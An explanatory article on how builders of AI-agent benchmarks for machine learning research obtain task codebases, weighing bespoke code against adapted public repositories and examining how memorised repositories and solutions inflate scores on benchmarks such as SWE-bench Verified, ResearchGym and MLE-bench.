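# Writing evaluation codebases from scratch or adapting open-source repositories for machine learning tasks

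## What a task codebase is and the ways to obtain one

Evaluations of AI agents on machine learning work give the agent a problem from the field, such as training a model or repairing an experiment, and score what it produces. The agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the output in a loop until it submits a result or runs out of time. In most tests, the agent also starts with some files, such as training scripts, data loaders and implementations of older methods. These files are the task codebase. The people who build the test can write the code themselves (a bespoke codebase) or adapt a project that other researchers have published (an adapted repository). Some builders have also used private codebases, which were written for real work and never made public.

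Whether a codebase is written from scratch or adapted from a public repository affects how to interpret an agent's score. Language models train on large amounts of public code, so an agent that does well in a public repository may be doing research or remembering code it has seen, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Using code that no model has seen removes much of that doubt, but somebody has to write it, and it can easily end up simpler than the code researchers work with every day.

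### One task from the opening files to the score

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. One task, for example, uses SICK, a public dataset of sentence pairs, each rated for how related its two sentences are in meaning. The agent must predict the ratings for a set of test pairs. Four files define the task: project_description.md describes the problem, prepare.py sets up the data, evaluate.py computes the score, and metadata.yaml records details about the task.

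*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRS-Bench tasks, in which an agent starts with a training set, test inputs without the answers, and 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. It gets no model code, so it writes its own. AIRA-dojo, one of the programs researchers use to run agents on these tasks, prompts the language model to draft a complete solution and runs the draft. It then prompts the model to fix drafts that crash and improve drafts that run, building on the version with the highest validation score. The agent can get a validation score by holding back part of the training data and predicting that part, but it never sees the test score.

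The agent's code must write its predictions to submission.csv, which evaluate.py compares with the true ratings. The metric is the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when the predictions rank the pairs exactly as the true ratings do. The best published result on this task is 0.854, from 2024.

A correlation cannot go straight into an average with, say, the error of a time series forecast, so AIRS-Bench rescales each score. Let s be the agent's score, s_min the worst score that any agent obtained, s_sota the best published score and s_opt the perfect score. The normalized score is then

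NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)), with φ(s) = −log10 |s − s_opt|

An agent that matches the published result scores 1, while the worst valid result and any invalid submission score 0. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst agent reached 0.50 and a new one reaches 0.80. Then φ is 0.301 for the worst agent, 0.699 for the new one and 0.836 for the published result of 0.854. This gives the new agent a normalized score of about 0.74, compared with 0.85 on a linear scale. The logarithm gives more weight to improvements near a perfect score, which is reasonable where the final few points are the hardest to gain.

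The published result serves here as what evaluation builders call a reference solution. It shows that somebody has done the task, and other attempts are measured against it.

### The triple (R, T, g)

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a triple (R, T, g). R is the starting repository. T is the task description, which gives the research goal, the constraints and the scores of existing methods. The grader, g, is a program that scores the files the agent leaves behind. If ŝ is the state of those files when the grader runs, g(ŝ) is a list of scores, one for each sub-task, with one sub-task marked as primary. A run can also have a budget B of hours and money.

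In the SICK task, R holds data but no model code, T is the project description, and g is evaluate.py. By contrast, in a ResearchGym task on tokenization (cutting text into the units a language model reads) for materials science, R contains dataset loaders and working versions of earlier methods. The goal in T is to improve F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, on 12 sub-tasks. The budget is 12 hours and $10 of model use. Agents on ResearchGym may call the grader while they work.

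The triple excludes the language model and the program that runs it, so different agents can attempt the same task. The letters vary between papers. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also splits a task into three parts (an instruction, a workspace and a rubric), but uses R for the rubric, which corresponds to g here.

The way a builder obtains the code determines the starting files R, which limit the task T and the grader g. T can only require work that R leaves undone, and g can only measure what the files make measurable. If R is a published project with its main method removed, T is more or less limited to replacing that method, g can reuse the paper's evaluation scripts, and the paper's numbers provide the scale. A builder who writes R from scratch can set almost any task, but may have no published number for comparison, and then has to produce a reference solution as well.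 If R contains no code, g can't depend on how the agent's program works, so it has to use a fixed output format such as submission.csv.

### What a model may already know

Contamination is the presence of a task, its solution or closely related material in a model's training data. Lupidi and colleagues list it first among the difficulties of evaluating research agents, because models often memorise solutions to benchmarks. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that if a solution is openly available online, nobody can establish whether an agent solved the task or recalled it.

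The usual first defence against testing a model on material it has already seen is to use only material that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data end. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for the leading models of August 2025, and took papers only from conferences whose proceedings came out after January 2025. They also checked for earlier preprints and found two from October 2024, which were still after the cutoff, but by about three weeks rather than the months the conference dates suggested. The date to compare with the cutoff is therefore the material's first public appearance in any form.

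A date check of this kind holds only for particular models, because a repository that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next. Builders who release their tasks add to what later models can learn, and the ResearchGym team released both its tasks and the records of its agents' runs. A date check also does not stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test, so the same team blocked 160 web addresses to prevent this.

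A model can know quite different things about a task, so asking whether it has seen the task is also too coarse. One RExBench task, for example, starts from the public code for WinoDict, a 2023 paper on whether language models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The agent has to change the code so that the test items use existing English words of specified frequencies, in the correct inflected form.

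A model is unlikely to know the solution to this task, meaning the edits that produce the new dataset, because Edwards and colleagues wrote those edits themselves and keep them in private storage. If a model did know them, its score would be very weak evidence of research ability.

The agent might already know the repository, including its file names, its layout, the function that builds the original dataset, and its coding conventions. Keeping the solution private doesn't prevent this repository familiarity, because the WinoDict code is public. It is less clear how to treat this familiarity. Some of it is realistic, since researchers who extend a project often know it well. But an agent that already knows where everything is skips the work of reading unfamiliar code, so its score is a misleading guide to how it would do on a company's internal code.

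It will also know the general methods and libraries of the field, such as how to load a language model in Python or compute a correlation. Human researchers bring the same knowledge, so calling it contamination makes little sense, and no choice of codebase would remove it.

Claims that a benchmark is free of contamination usually cover only part of what a model may have already seen. Edwards and colleagues describe RExBench as robust to contamination because its solutions do not exist anywhere online. That is a good argument about the solutions, but it doesn't address whether models have seen the repositories. Part of a solution can also be public. For two of the 12 tasks, the idea for the new experiment came from another published paper and only its implementation on top of the given codebase was unpublished, so a model could have read the idea but would still have had to write the code.

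Lupidi and colleagues also call AIRS-Bench uncontaminated, and in the same passage they stress that agents get no baseline code. Withholding that code limits what an agent can read during the test, but it is weak support for the claim because the tasks rest on published datasets and results, which the model may have seen in training.

### The range of starting points

People who build task codebases have used at least five kinds of starting point. The table gives one example of each, ordered by how much of an existing project the agent is given.

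| Starting point | Example | R: what the agent opens | T: what it has to do | g: what earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | Data only | Solve a stated problem from nothing | Predictions against hidden answers |
| Code written for the test | RE-Bench, as Garikaparthi and colleagues list it | Hand-crafted task with a baseline solution | Improve on the baseline | Measured performance |
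| Public repository, part removed | ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | Data, evaluation scripts and older methods | Invent a method to replace the missing one | The original paper's metrics |
| Public repository, new experiment | RExBench, Edwards and colleagues | The published code and paper | Implement one specified extension | Agreement with a private reference result |
| A researcher's own workspace | ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues | A project directory as it stood mid-work | Carry out the researcher's next request | A yes-or-no checklist |

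RE-Bench is a set of seven problems in language model training and coding, with 71 human attempts for comparison, according to a survey table by Lupidi and colleagues. The table also indicates that agents receive a baseline solution. Garikaparthi and colleagues list RE-Bench's source as "hand-crafted", while they list papers, Kaggle competitions or repositories for most other benchmarks in their comparison. In their table's contamination column, RE-Bench and the other three hand-crafted benchmarks get an intermediate mark. The table doesn't include reasons for the individual marks, but they fit the distinctions above, since a new task can still depend on well-known techniques, and its code becomes public once its builders publish it.

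Hand-made tasks are not always tidy either. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) uses manually crafted tasks based on the daily difficulties of AI research, and Lin and colleagues credit it with workspaces that contain drafts, logs and other traces of earlier work. They do not credit RE-Bench with such workspaces. Under their definition, a base repository or an empty scaffold alone does not count as work in progress.

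The five starting points differ in exposure, realism and engineering effort, and none does well on all three. Exposure is highest for public repositories and lowest for code that its owners have kept private or that builders have just written. Public repositories are realistic because they contain code that researchers wrote for their own purposes, although a published release is usually cleaner than the directory it came from. A workspace copied in the middle of a project also keeps the failed attempts and outdated files. Effort is harder to rank because each route requires different work. Writing from scratch means producing the code, the grader and often the reference solution. Adapting a repository saves most of the writing, but the builder has to get old code running and, if a method must be removed, find every trace of it. To use private work, the builder has to find people willing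 to hand over their projects, then reconstruct what the directory contained at the point where the task begins. Supplying no code probably takes the least effort, but such a test cannot show how an agent handles code that someone else wrote.

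## What models remember of public repositories and how far it raises their scores

Most of the evidence on what models remember of public code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs that developers have already fixed in 12 popular Python projects, such as the web framework Django. For each bug, the agent gets the repository as it stood before the fix and the issue (the bug report on GitHub), and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, points out that the benchmark mainly tests simple fixes in a few well-known repositories. Such fixes are quite different from machine learning research, but adapted repositories carry a similar risk, because the model's training data may include the code, the answer or both.

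### Detecting remembered code

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first signs of contamination came from the company's own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and placed its introduction around Django 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. This is closer to repository familiarity than to memory of a solution. The model had information about Django from after the date of the code it was given, which a programmer new to the project could not have worked out from the files.

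OpenAI then tested more systematically whether models remembered the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, correct fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its instructions to the other model, try different questions, or supply the opening words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers to the other model, so another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

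All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. Given a task ID and part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that developers had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the four lines of code they had removed, along with the comment above them. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and returned the new pattern for valid usernames with the correct line numbers.

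These examples show that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 each model could reproduce. Short fixes are also ambiguous evidence. GPT-5.2 was told in its hint that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and many programmers would respond with the same two-line check. But the fix also checks for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint and is harder to attribute to a good guess. Even if a model can produce a fix after 15 rounds of tailored questioning, it may not use that fix in an ordinary run.

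OpenAI also found that many of the tasks were faulty, apart from contamination. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had flaws serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required one particular implementation (35.5% of the audited problems), while others checked features missing from the description (18.8%). In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) puts the number of flawed tasks at about 82, or 16.4% of the 500.

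Memory of a repository raises scores more when the tests are flawed. If a test requires a name that the task description omits, an agent will almost certainly fail unless it already knows the name. OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to succeed for this reason. This particular advantage should be smaller on many machine learning tasks, where the grader measures a trained model's accuracy on hidden data and doesn't check function names. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by Jarmak's account it withdrew that advice in July 2026 after an audit of that benchmark too.

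The completion test is a simpler way to detect memory and requires no knowledge of any solution. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, used it to choose repositories for a benchmark of building, monitoring and repairing software in Java and Go. It works as follows:

1. Take 20 snippets from the repository's build files, test files and automation settings.
2. Pick a random starting point in each snippet, give the model the next 50 tokens and ask it to continue.
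3. Compare the model's 50-token prediction with the true text.
4. Flag the snippet if the match passes any of five thresholds, such as a shared run of more than 30 tokens.
5. Divide the number of flagged snippets by the number sampled. This gives the repository's contamination rate, C.

The rates varied widely between repositories. For Claude Sonnet 4, they ran from 10% for junit-framework, a Java testing tool, to 73% for fastjson2, a Java data library. They also varied between models. On beego, a web framework for Go, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 56% and GPT-4o had 0%. A low rate for one model is therefore weak evidence that another model hasn't memorised the repository.

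Tang and colleagues excluded repositories with a rate of 20% or more. They allowed rates above zero because even the cleanest repositories scored 10%, which they attributed to patterns found throughout public code. With 20 snippets, four flagged snippets are enough to exclude a repository, but the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 20 runs from about 6% to 44%. Several published rates are not multiples of 5%, so some repositories must have had fewer than 20 usable snippets. Despite the cut-off, one of the benchmark's build tasks uses Caddy, a web server with a rate of 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 and an average of 20% over the two models.

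The completion test is best at finding text that a model can recite. A model that can't continue a test file word for word might still know where a project keeps its database code, which is probably more useful to an agent. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) came closer to testing this kind of knowledge by giving models only the text of an issue and asking which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76%. Not all of that is memory, because some issues name the faulty module or quote an error message that includes a file path, but it is high for models that could not look at the repository.

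In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts examine in more detail what models recall of SWE-bench Verified. The experts split each issue into pieces and showed them to a model over several rounds, from broad to specific, starting with the task ID and a few pieces. The model had no access to the repository. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They sorted the evidence into recall of affected files or symbols, the repair logic, and the actual patch or tests. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed some evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed recall of the patch or tests.

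A model that recalls a patch has memorized the solution. Naming the right file is weaker evidence of memorization, because a model that has read a lot of Django code could often infer the file from the subject of the bug without having seen the issue. The 65% therefore probably reflects both contamination of the task and familiarity with the repository. The distinction matters to anyone who adapts a repository, because only the familiarity would carry over to a new task in the same code.

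### Disguising a familiar repository

To estimate how much this memory raises scores, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that changes how a repository looks to the agent without changing what the code does. An agent that relies on familiar names and locations should do worse after the change, while one that solves tasks by reading and reasoning about the code should do about as well as before.

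The system makes four kinds of change:

- Rewording: a language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that the new version keeps every requirement.
- Renaming: the repository's own files, modules, classes and functions get new names. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" wherever else it occurs. The names of outside libraries and of Python's built-in functions stay the same.
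- Reordering: functions and classes appear in a different order within a file, subject to the constraint that anything a definition needs when Python loads the file still comes before it.
- Rewriting: an agent restates the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, with the bug left in.

A translation layer between the agent and the real repository handles renaming. The agent sees only the new names, and the system converts the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. Reordering and rewriting change the files themselves, so Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each altered repository to confirm that working features still worked and that the bug was still there. Human reviewers also inspected 100 sampled tasks for each kind of change.

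The table gives the share of tasks solved in a single run, along with the average number of actions per task.

| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes | Fall in points | Actions, original to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20.5 to 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11.3 to 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46.2 to 99.8 |
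| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not reported | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51.0 to 92.4 |

The falls range from 6.0 to 14.4 points, but the largest isn't comparable with the others. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, where a disguise should lower scores the most. Over the full 500 tasks, the falls range from 6.0 to 11.2 points. Three of the four models are small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Those could remember more, but they could also be better at navigating unfamiliar code.

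Renaming had by far the largest effect of any single change. It accounts for all of DeepSeek's fall, most of GPT 5.1's and a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points. Reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points and rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8, but comparing them with renaming is somewhat unfair because renaming covered the entire repository. Chen and colleagues limited reordering to the files that the true fix touches and rewriting to the code around the fix, because doing more would have been too expensive. An agent looking for a bug spends much of its time in other files, where the order and style of the code were still familiar.

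The disguise also made agents do more work. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and read about 3.5 times as many input tokens. Exploration accounted for 83.6% of the additional actions for DeepSeek and 81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, while comparatively few were edits or tests. Exploration here means moving around the repository, searching, reading files and running small experiments to see how the code behaves. The increase in exploration suggests that much of what the agents lost was knowledge of where things are.

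One example is a bug in which Django overwrites a display method that the user has defined. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method's familiar name in the directory that holds Django's database models, found the right file at once and took 37 actions to fix the bug. In the disguised version, the agent listed directories, searched source and test files, read configuration files and built a small example to confirm what the code did. It took 217 actions to reach the same fix.

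DeepSeek explored far more than the GPT models even in the original repository, and it lost the fewest points. The same contrast appeared when Chen and colleagues had agents answer 144 questions about three repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek's barely changed (72.97 to 72.42), though it took 43% more actions. It seems that an agent can make up for much of the lost memory by exploring more, so part of the benefit of memory is a run with fewer actions rather than a higher score.

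### Whether the disguise only makes the tasks harder

These falls in score may not be due to lost memory alone, because names also carry meaning. A programmer who has never seen Django can guess that QuerySet has something to do with database queries, whereas LedgerSuite sounds like accounting software. Renaming could therefore slow down any reader, including one with no memory of the project.

Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that date from after the model's release, so it can't have seen the issues or their fixes in training. Disguising these issues did not lower its score, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in general.

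| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 older issues | 110 newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the original repository | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Solved in the disguised repository | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Change in actions per task | +76% | +8% |
| Change in input tokens | +255% | +22% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues and does not make tasks harder to solve. The pass rates support this less strongly than they appear to. On the older issues, the model lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss on the 110 newer issues would lower the score from 17.27% to about 13.1%, a loss of 4 or 5 of the 19 tasks it solved.

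A set of 110 tasks can easily miss an effect of that size, because agents don't solve the same tasks every time. Suppose five of the 19 solved tasks failed after the disguise and five others succeeded. The total would be unchanged, but the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 6 tasks, which is wide enough to hide a true loss of 4 or 5. If results changed at that rate, it would take around 450 tasks to detect a 4-point fall reliably. The control is evidence against a larger effect, since a fall of 11.2 points, the same as on the older issues, would have meant losing about 12 tasks and solving only 7.

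The figures for effort are more convincing. With the disguise, the agent's actions rose by 76% on the older issues and 8% on the newer ones, while its input tokens rose by 255% and 22%. If the agent had been struggling mainly with misleading names, it should have struggled in both sets. Even without the disguise, it took more actions on the newer issues (15.8 per task, compared with 11.3), as one would expect if it had no shortcut there. However, the newer issues are clearly harder. The agent failed more than 80% of them, so its average effort there mostly describes failed attempts. The control also covers only one model.

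Memory probably accounts for a good part of the 11.2 points, and loss of meaning for some of the rest. A better disguise could separate the two by using names that are unfamiliar but equally informative, such as "Lookup" for "Query". If scores still fell, loss of meaning could not plausibly explain the drop.

### New tasks in well-known code

In a RExBench task, the agent may have seen the repository but can't have seen the private solution. The newer issues in Chen and colleagues' control are roughly similar, and disguising the code in those issues did not change the pass rate. Taken at face value, this would mean that familiarity with the code adds little to the score when the agent hasn't seen the solution, and that the drop on the older issues came mostly from memory of the tasks themselves.

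The control can't fully support that conclusion, because the 110 newer issues come from a different set of repositories than the 500 older ones, and the paper doesn't report separate pass rates for the well-known repositories. Chen and colleagues note that the disguise added more effort in widely used, long-standing projects, so familiarity with a repository may well save work even when the issue is new. Settling this would require several hundred new issues from well-known projects alone, each tried with and without the disguise.

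Saved effort can raise a score when a run has a limit. Chen and colleagues allowed 250 actions per task, and the agent in the Django example used 217. With a limit of 200, the same agent would have failed. On ResearchGym's $10 budget, an agent that has to read three times as much text before it starts has less money left for its experiments. Time limits probably matter less in machine learning tasks, because training runs tend to take up most of the hours and a few extra minutes of reading make little difference.

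When a task asks the agent to replace a published project's main method, the original project is still public. If the project appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff, the task is more like the older issues, where the model may have seen both the code and the answer.

### Comparing public tasks with unseen ones

The disguise changes the appearance of a task and leaves the task itself alone. A matched control does more or less the opposite. It gives the agent different tasks, ones that have never been public but resemble the public set as closely as possible. For a model m, Jarmak defines the inflation gap as

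inflation gap(m) = score(m, public tasks) − score(m, matched control)

The public and control sets must use the same agent program, instructions, tools and scoring. For coding tasks, the sets should also match in programming language, repository size, issue style, expected fix size and how much searching the agent must do before editing. If a model scored 60% on the public set and 50% on the control set, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

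Jarmak cautions that such a gap combines several effects, including memory of the tasks, familiarity with the repositories and adaptation by the people who build agents. Developers who repeatedly test an agent on the same public benchmark will keep the changes that raise its score, so the agent can become fitted to the benchmark even if the underlying model has never seen it. The gap also varies between runs and between models, so each model needs its own repeated runs, and nobody can use an average gap to correct a whole leaderboard.

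The main difficulty is matching the public and control sets. With the older issues as the public set and the newer ones as the control, the formula gives 46.8 − 17.3, or about 29.5 points, for GPT-5.4-mini. Disguising the older issues lowered the model's score on them by 11.2 points to 35.6%, still about twice its rate on the newer ones. Some of the remaining 18 points could come from memory that survives renaming, since a model might recognise a Django bug from its logic. But differences in difficulty could explain all 18 points, and the data can't separate the two.

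The gap is larger still on DevOps-Gym, where the agent program OpenHands, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 23.87% of the repair tasks, compared with 70.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Tang and colleagues mention contamination as a possible partial cause. But DevOps-Gym's tasks also use Java and Go and involve more complicated build systems, so the two benchmarks are far from matched.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) limits its comparison to popular Python projects. It tests two Claude models that often appear in top-ranking agents on SWE-bench Verified. According to Jarmak, the models did about three times as well overall on that benchmark as on the control tasks, and six times as well at locating the right files. The size of the advantage in locating files is consistent with what happened when Chen and colleagues changed the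 names. But Jarmak warns that the comparison did not establish that the individual issues were equally difficult, so the ratios are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

Evaluators can build a control set in three ways. They can repeat the original collection process and keep the results private, which gives the most protection but takes the most work. They can collect recent tasks of the same kind, although these may also differ in content and difficulty. Or they can construct twins of the public tasks, which only works for models whose training data end before the twins appear.

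The most careful examples come from outside programming. Jarmak describes a 2024 study in which Haimes and colleagues built closely matched versions of a public question-answering benchmark and required them to pass four statistical checks of similarity. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the matched ones. Also in 2024, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a school arithmetic benchmark and found that scores fell by up to 8 points, though many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Neither figure can be used to correct scores on code benchmarks. The variation between models is perhaps more useful, since it suggests that a public benchmark can badly inflate one model's score while giving a nearly accurate score for another.

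Familiarity with the original code need not dominate a model's results, even when the model has almost certainly seen that code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced *MirrorCode* in June, a benchmark developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it has no internet access. Its version must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent has never seen. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests when rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The run took 14 hours and cost $251, and Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

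Most of MirrorCode's 25 target programs are open source, so Epoch AI screened them for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. Epoch AI therefore concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. It expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code.

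That reading seems fair, with some reservations. The programs differ in difficulty, so an agent might fail on a remembered program because it is large. A screen can also miss knowledge that a model can't recite. The results also don't show how many points memory adds. On the public leaderboard, agents generally write each program once in Go and once in Ada, a much less common language. A model that remembers a program's Go source can't copy it directly into Ada, although it could still reuse the design. Epoch AI also keeps three of the target programs private, but that is too few for a matched control.

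### Evidence from machine learning tasks

The early evidence on machine learning tasks comes from MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts public data science contests. There was good reason to suspect contamination. Winners often describe their methods in public posts, and the base version of GPT-4 could continue the data file from Kaggle's well-known Titanic survival competition when given the first few rows. The benchmark's builders ran two experiments to test whether such exposure raised scores.

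The first experiment measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training, so the builders defined familiarity with a document of N tokens as the average probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it:

familiarity = (1/N) × Σ p(token i | tokens before i)

They calculated this for the main page of each competition and its five most popular discussion posts, then compared it with the agent's score. If memory of winning solutions helped, the agent should have scored higher in the more familiar competitions, but familiarity and score were not correlated.

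For the second experiment, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and any text not essential to the task. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% (±0.6) of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% (±1.0) with the rewritten ones. They concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on their results, but did not guarantee the same for later models.

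These results are less reassuring in 2026 than they were at the time. GPT-4o won few medals, so its score had little room to fall, and a model may need some skill before it can use a half-remembered solution. More importantly, the second experiment changed only the wording of the task. Rewording had the smallest effect in SchrodingerRepo too, where the same agents lost 6 points or more when the names in the code were changed. MLE-bench agents write their programs from scratch, so there are no names in existing code to change. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether a model remembers the problem and its solutions, but not about whether it benefits from knowing the codebase.

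Newer research benchmarks have mostly tried to prevent contamination without measuring it. ResearchGym and RExBench take precautions but don't estimate how many points an agent gains from knowing the starting code. No one appears to have run a test like SchrodingerRepo on machine learning repositories yet.

The software figures would probably overstate the effect for most research code. Django has been widely used for many years, and its code and names appear in tutorials, forum answers and many other projects. The repository behind a typical research paper is smaller, and far fewer people copy it or write about it. The exceptions are popular research codebases and the large libraries that many projects build on, where a model's knowledge could be about as good as its knowledge of Django. Task builders can easily run the completion test on each repository they are considering, although a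 low rate would only rule out memory that a model can recite.

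## Turning a public research repository into a task

A published research repository usually contains scripts that fetch the data, training and evaluation code, older methods for comparison, and the authors' own method. The authors' method answers the question the paper asked, so a task builder has to change something before an agent can do new work there. One option is to delete that method and ask the agent to replace it (a removal task). Another is to leave the code whole and ask for an experiment that the authors never ran (an extension task). The procedure is much the same for both:

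1. Choose a project with public code and data, an objective metric, and experiments that fit the available time and hardware.
2. Run the original code and reproduce the published result. Without this step, nobody can tell a failed agent from a broken repository.
3. Take out the method, or write the new experiment in private as the reference solution.
4. Clean the files by pinning package versions, supplying missing data, and deleting scripts, settings and documents that give the answer away.
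5. Write the grader, usually around the paper's own evaluation scripts.
6. Run what is left to check that it works, and read it to check that no hint remains.

### Removing the authors' method

Garikaparthi and colleagues made the five ResearchGym tasks from papers that 2025 conferences selected for special presentation. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which apply the same method to a different dataset or setting.

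One task concerns continual learning, in which a model learns groups of image classes one after another and must not forget the earlier ones. The withheld method, SD-LoRA, is a variant of LoRA, which adapts a large model by training small matrices added to its layers. SD-LoRA splits each update into a direction and a magnitude. It freezes the directions learned for earlier groups and trains only the magnitudes and the newest direction.

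The builders had to remove the code for this split without breaking ordinary LoRA, which is a legitimate baseline. They found that a paper's method is usually spread across the repository, with parts in shared utilities, settings in shared configuration files, and its name in the options that switch between methods. Two authors compared their edits and settled each case by hand. For a task on matching images with captions, they deleted code branches that carried the method's abbreviation, trimmed its new loss functions, and changed the default options. For one on explaining time series predictions, they deleted ten scripts but kept some baseline folders that still contained the word "our". They also tried using language model agents to do the cleaning, with poor results.

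The team then put each withheld method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. This is good evidence that the data, the grader and the environment still work and that a solution exists. The test cannot detect leftover hints, because a repository full of them would also pass, so the team relied on reading the files to find them.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report that this reading confirmed that no hint of any method remained, but that claim is too strong for at least one task. In the continual learning repository, they kept a file that they admit could steer agents toward LoRA, and the task description tells the agent to "Leverage LoRa based or inspired techniques". In more than 20 runs on this task, every method the agent proposed combined LoRA with a penalty on changing important weights. None of the three main runs found the idea itself, the split into direction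 and magnitude, so the hint gave away only the family of methods. In the materials tokenization task, the stated goal is a strategy that "understands and prioritizes material terminology", which is fairly close to the withheld method of detecting material names and giving them priority when building the vocabulary.

### What agents achieved on ResearchGym

In the main experiment, a GPT-5 agent attempted each task three times, with limits of 12 hours and $10 per run. The table compares the agent's best run on each task's primary sub-task with the repository's strongest baseline and the withheld method. Higher scores are better in every row.

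| Task | Metric | Best of three runs | Baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Accuracy | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Materials tokenization | Micro-F1 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 |
| Matching images and captions | Recall, image to text / text to image | 58.95 / 70.00 | 60.65 / 69.90 | 63.35 / 70.30 |
| Explaining time series predictions | CPD (A) / CPD (Z) | 0.589 / 0.525 | 0.448 / 0.573 | 0.463 / 0.602 |
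| Reinforcement learning | Average return | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent improved on the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Completing a sub-task only requires a valid result. The agent's tokenization score is so low largely because no run finished both datasets in the primary sub-task.

The one successful run, on explaining time series predictions, beat the published solution on only one of two versions of the metric, though Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as surpassing that solution. The two versions, CPD (A) and CPD (Z), measure how well an explanation picks out the inputs that a prediction depends on. The run beat the published method by 27% on CPD (A) but fell 13% short of it on CPD (Z), where it also scored below the baseline. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain on CPD (A) and an 8% loss on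 CPD (Z). The result is still impressive for an agent working alone.

The team also ran each task once after giving the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea. In the continual learning task, the agent implemented the split into direction and magnitude faithfully and reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below its best run without the hint. In the reinforcement learning task, it understood the idea, but its code never produced the synthetic training data the method depends on, and the average return was 71. The team concludes that implementing ideas was a bigger obstacle for the agent than coming up with them.

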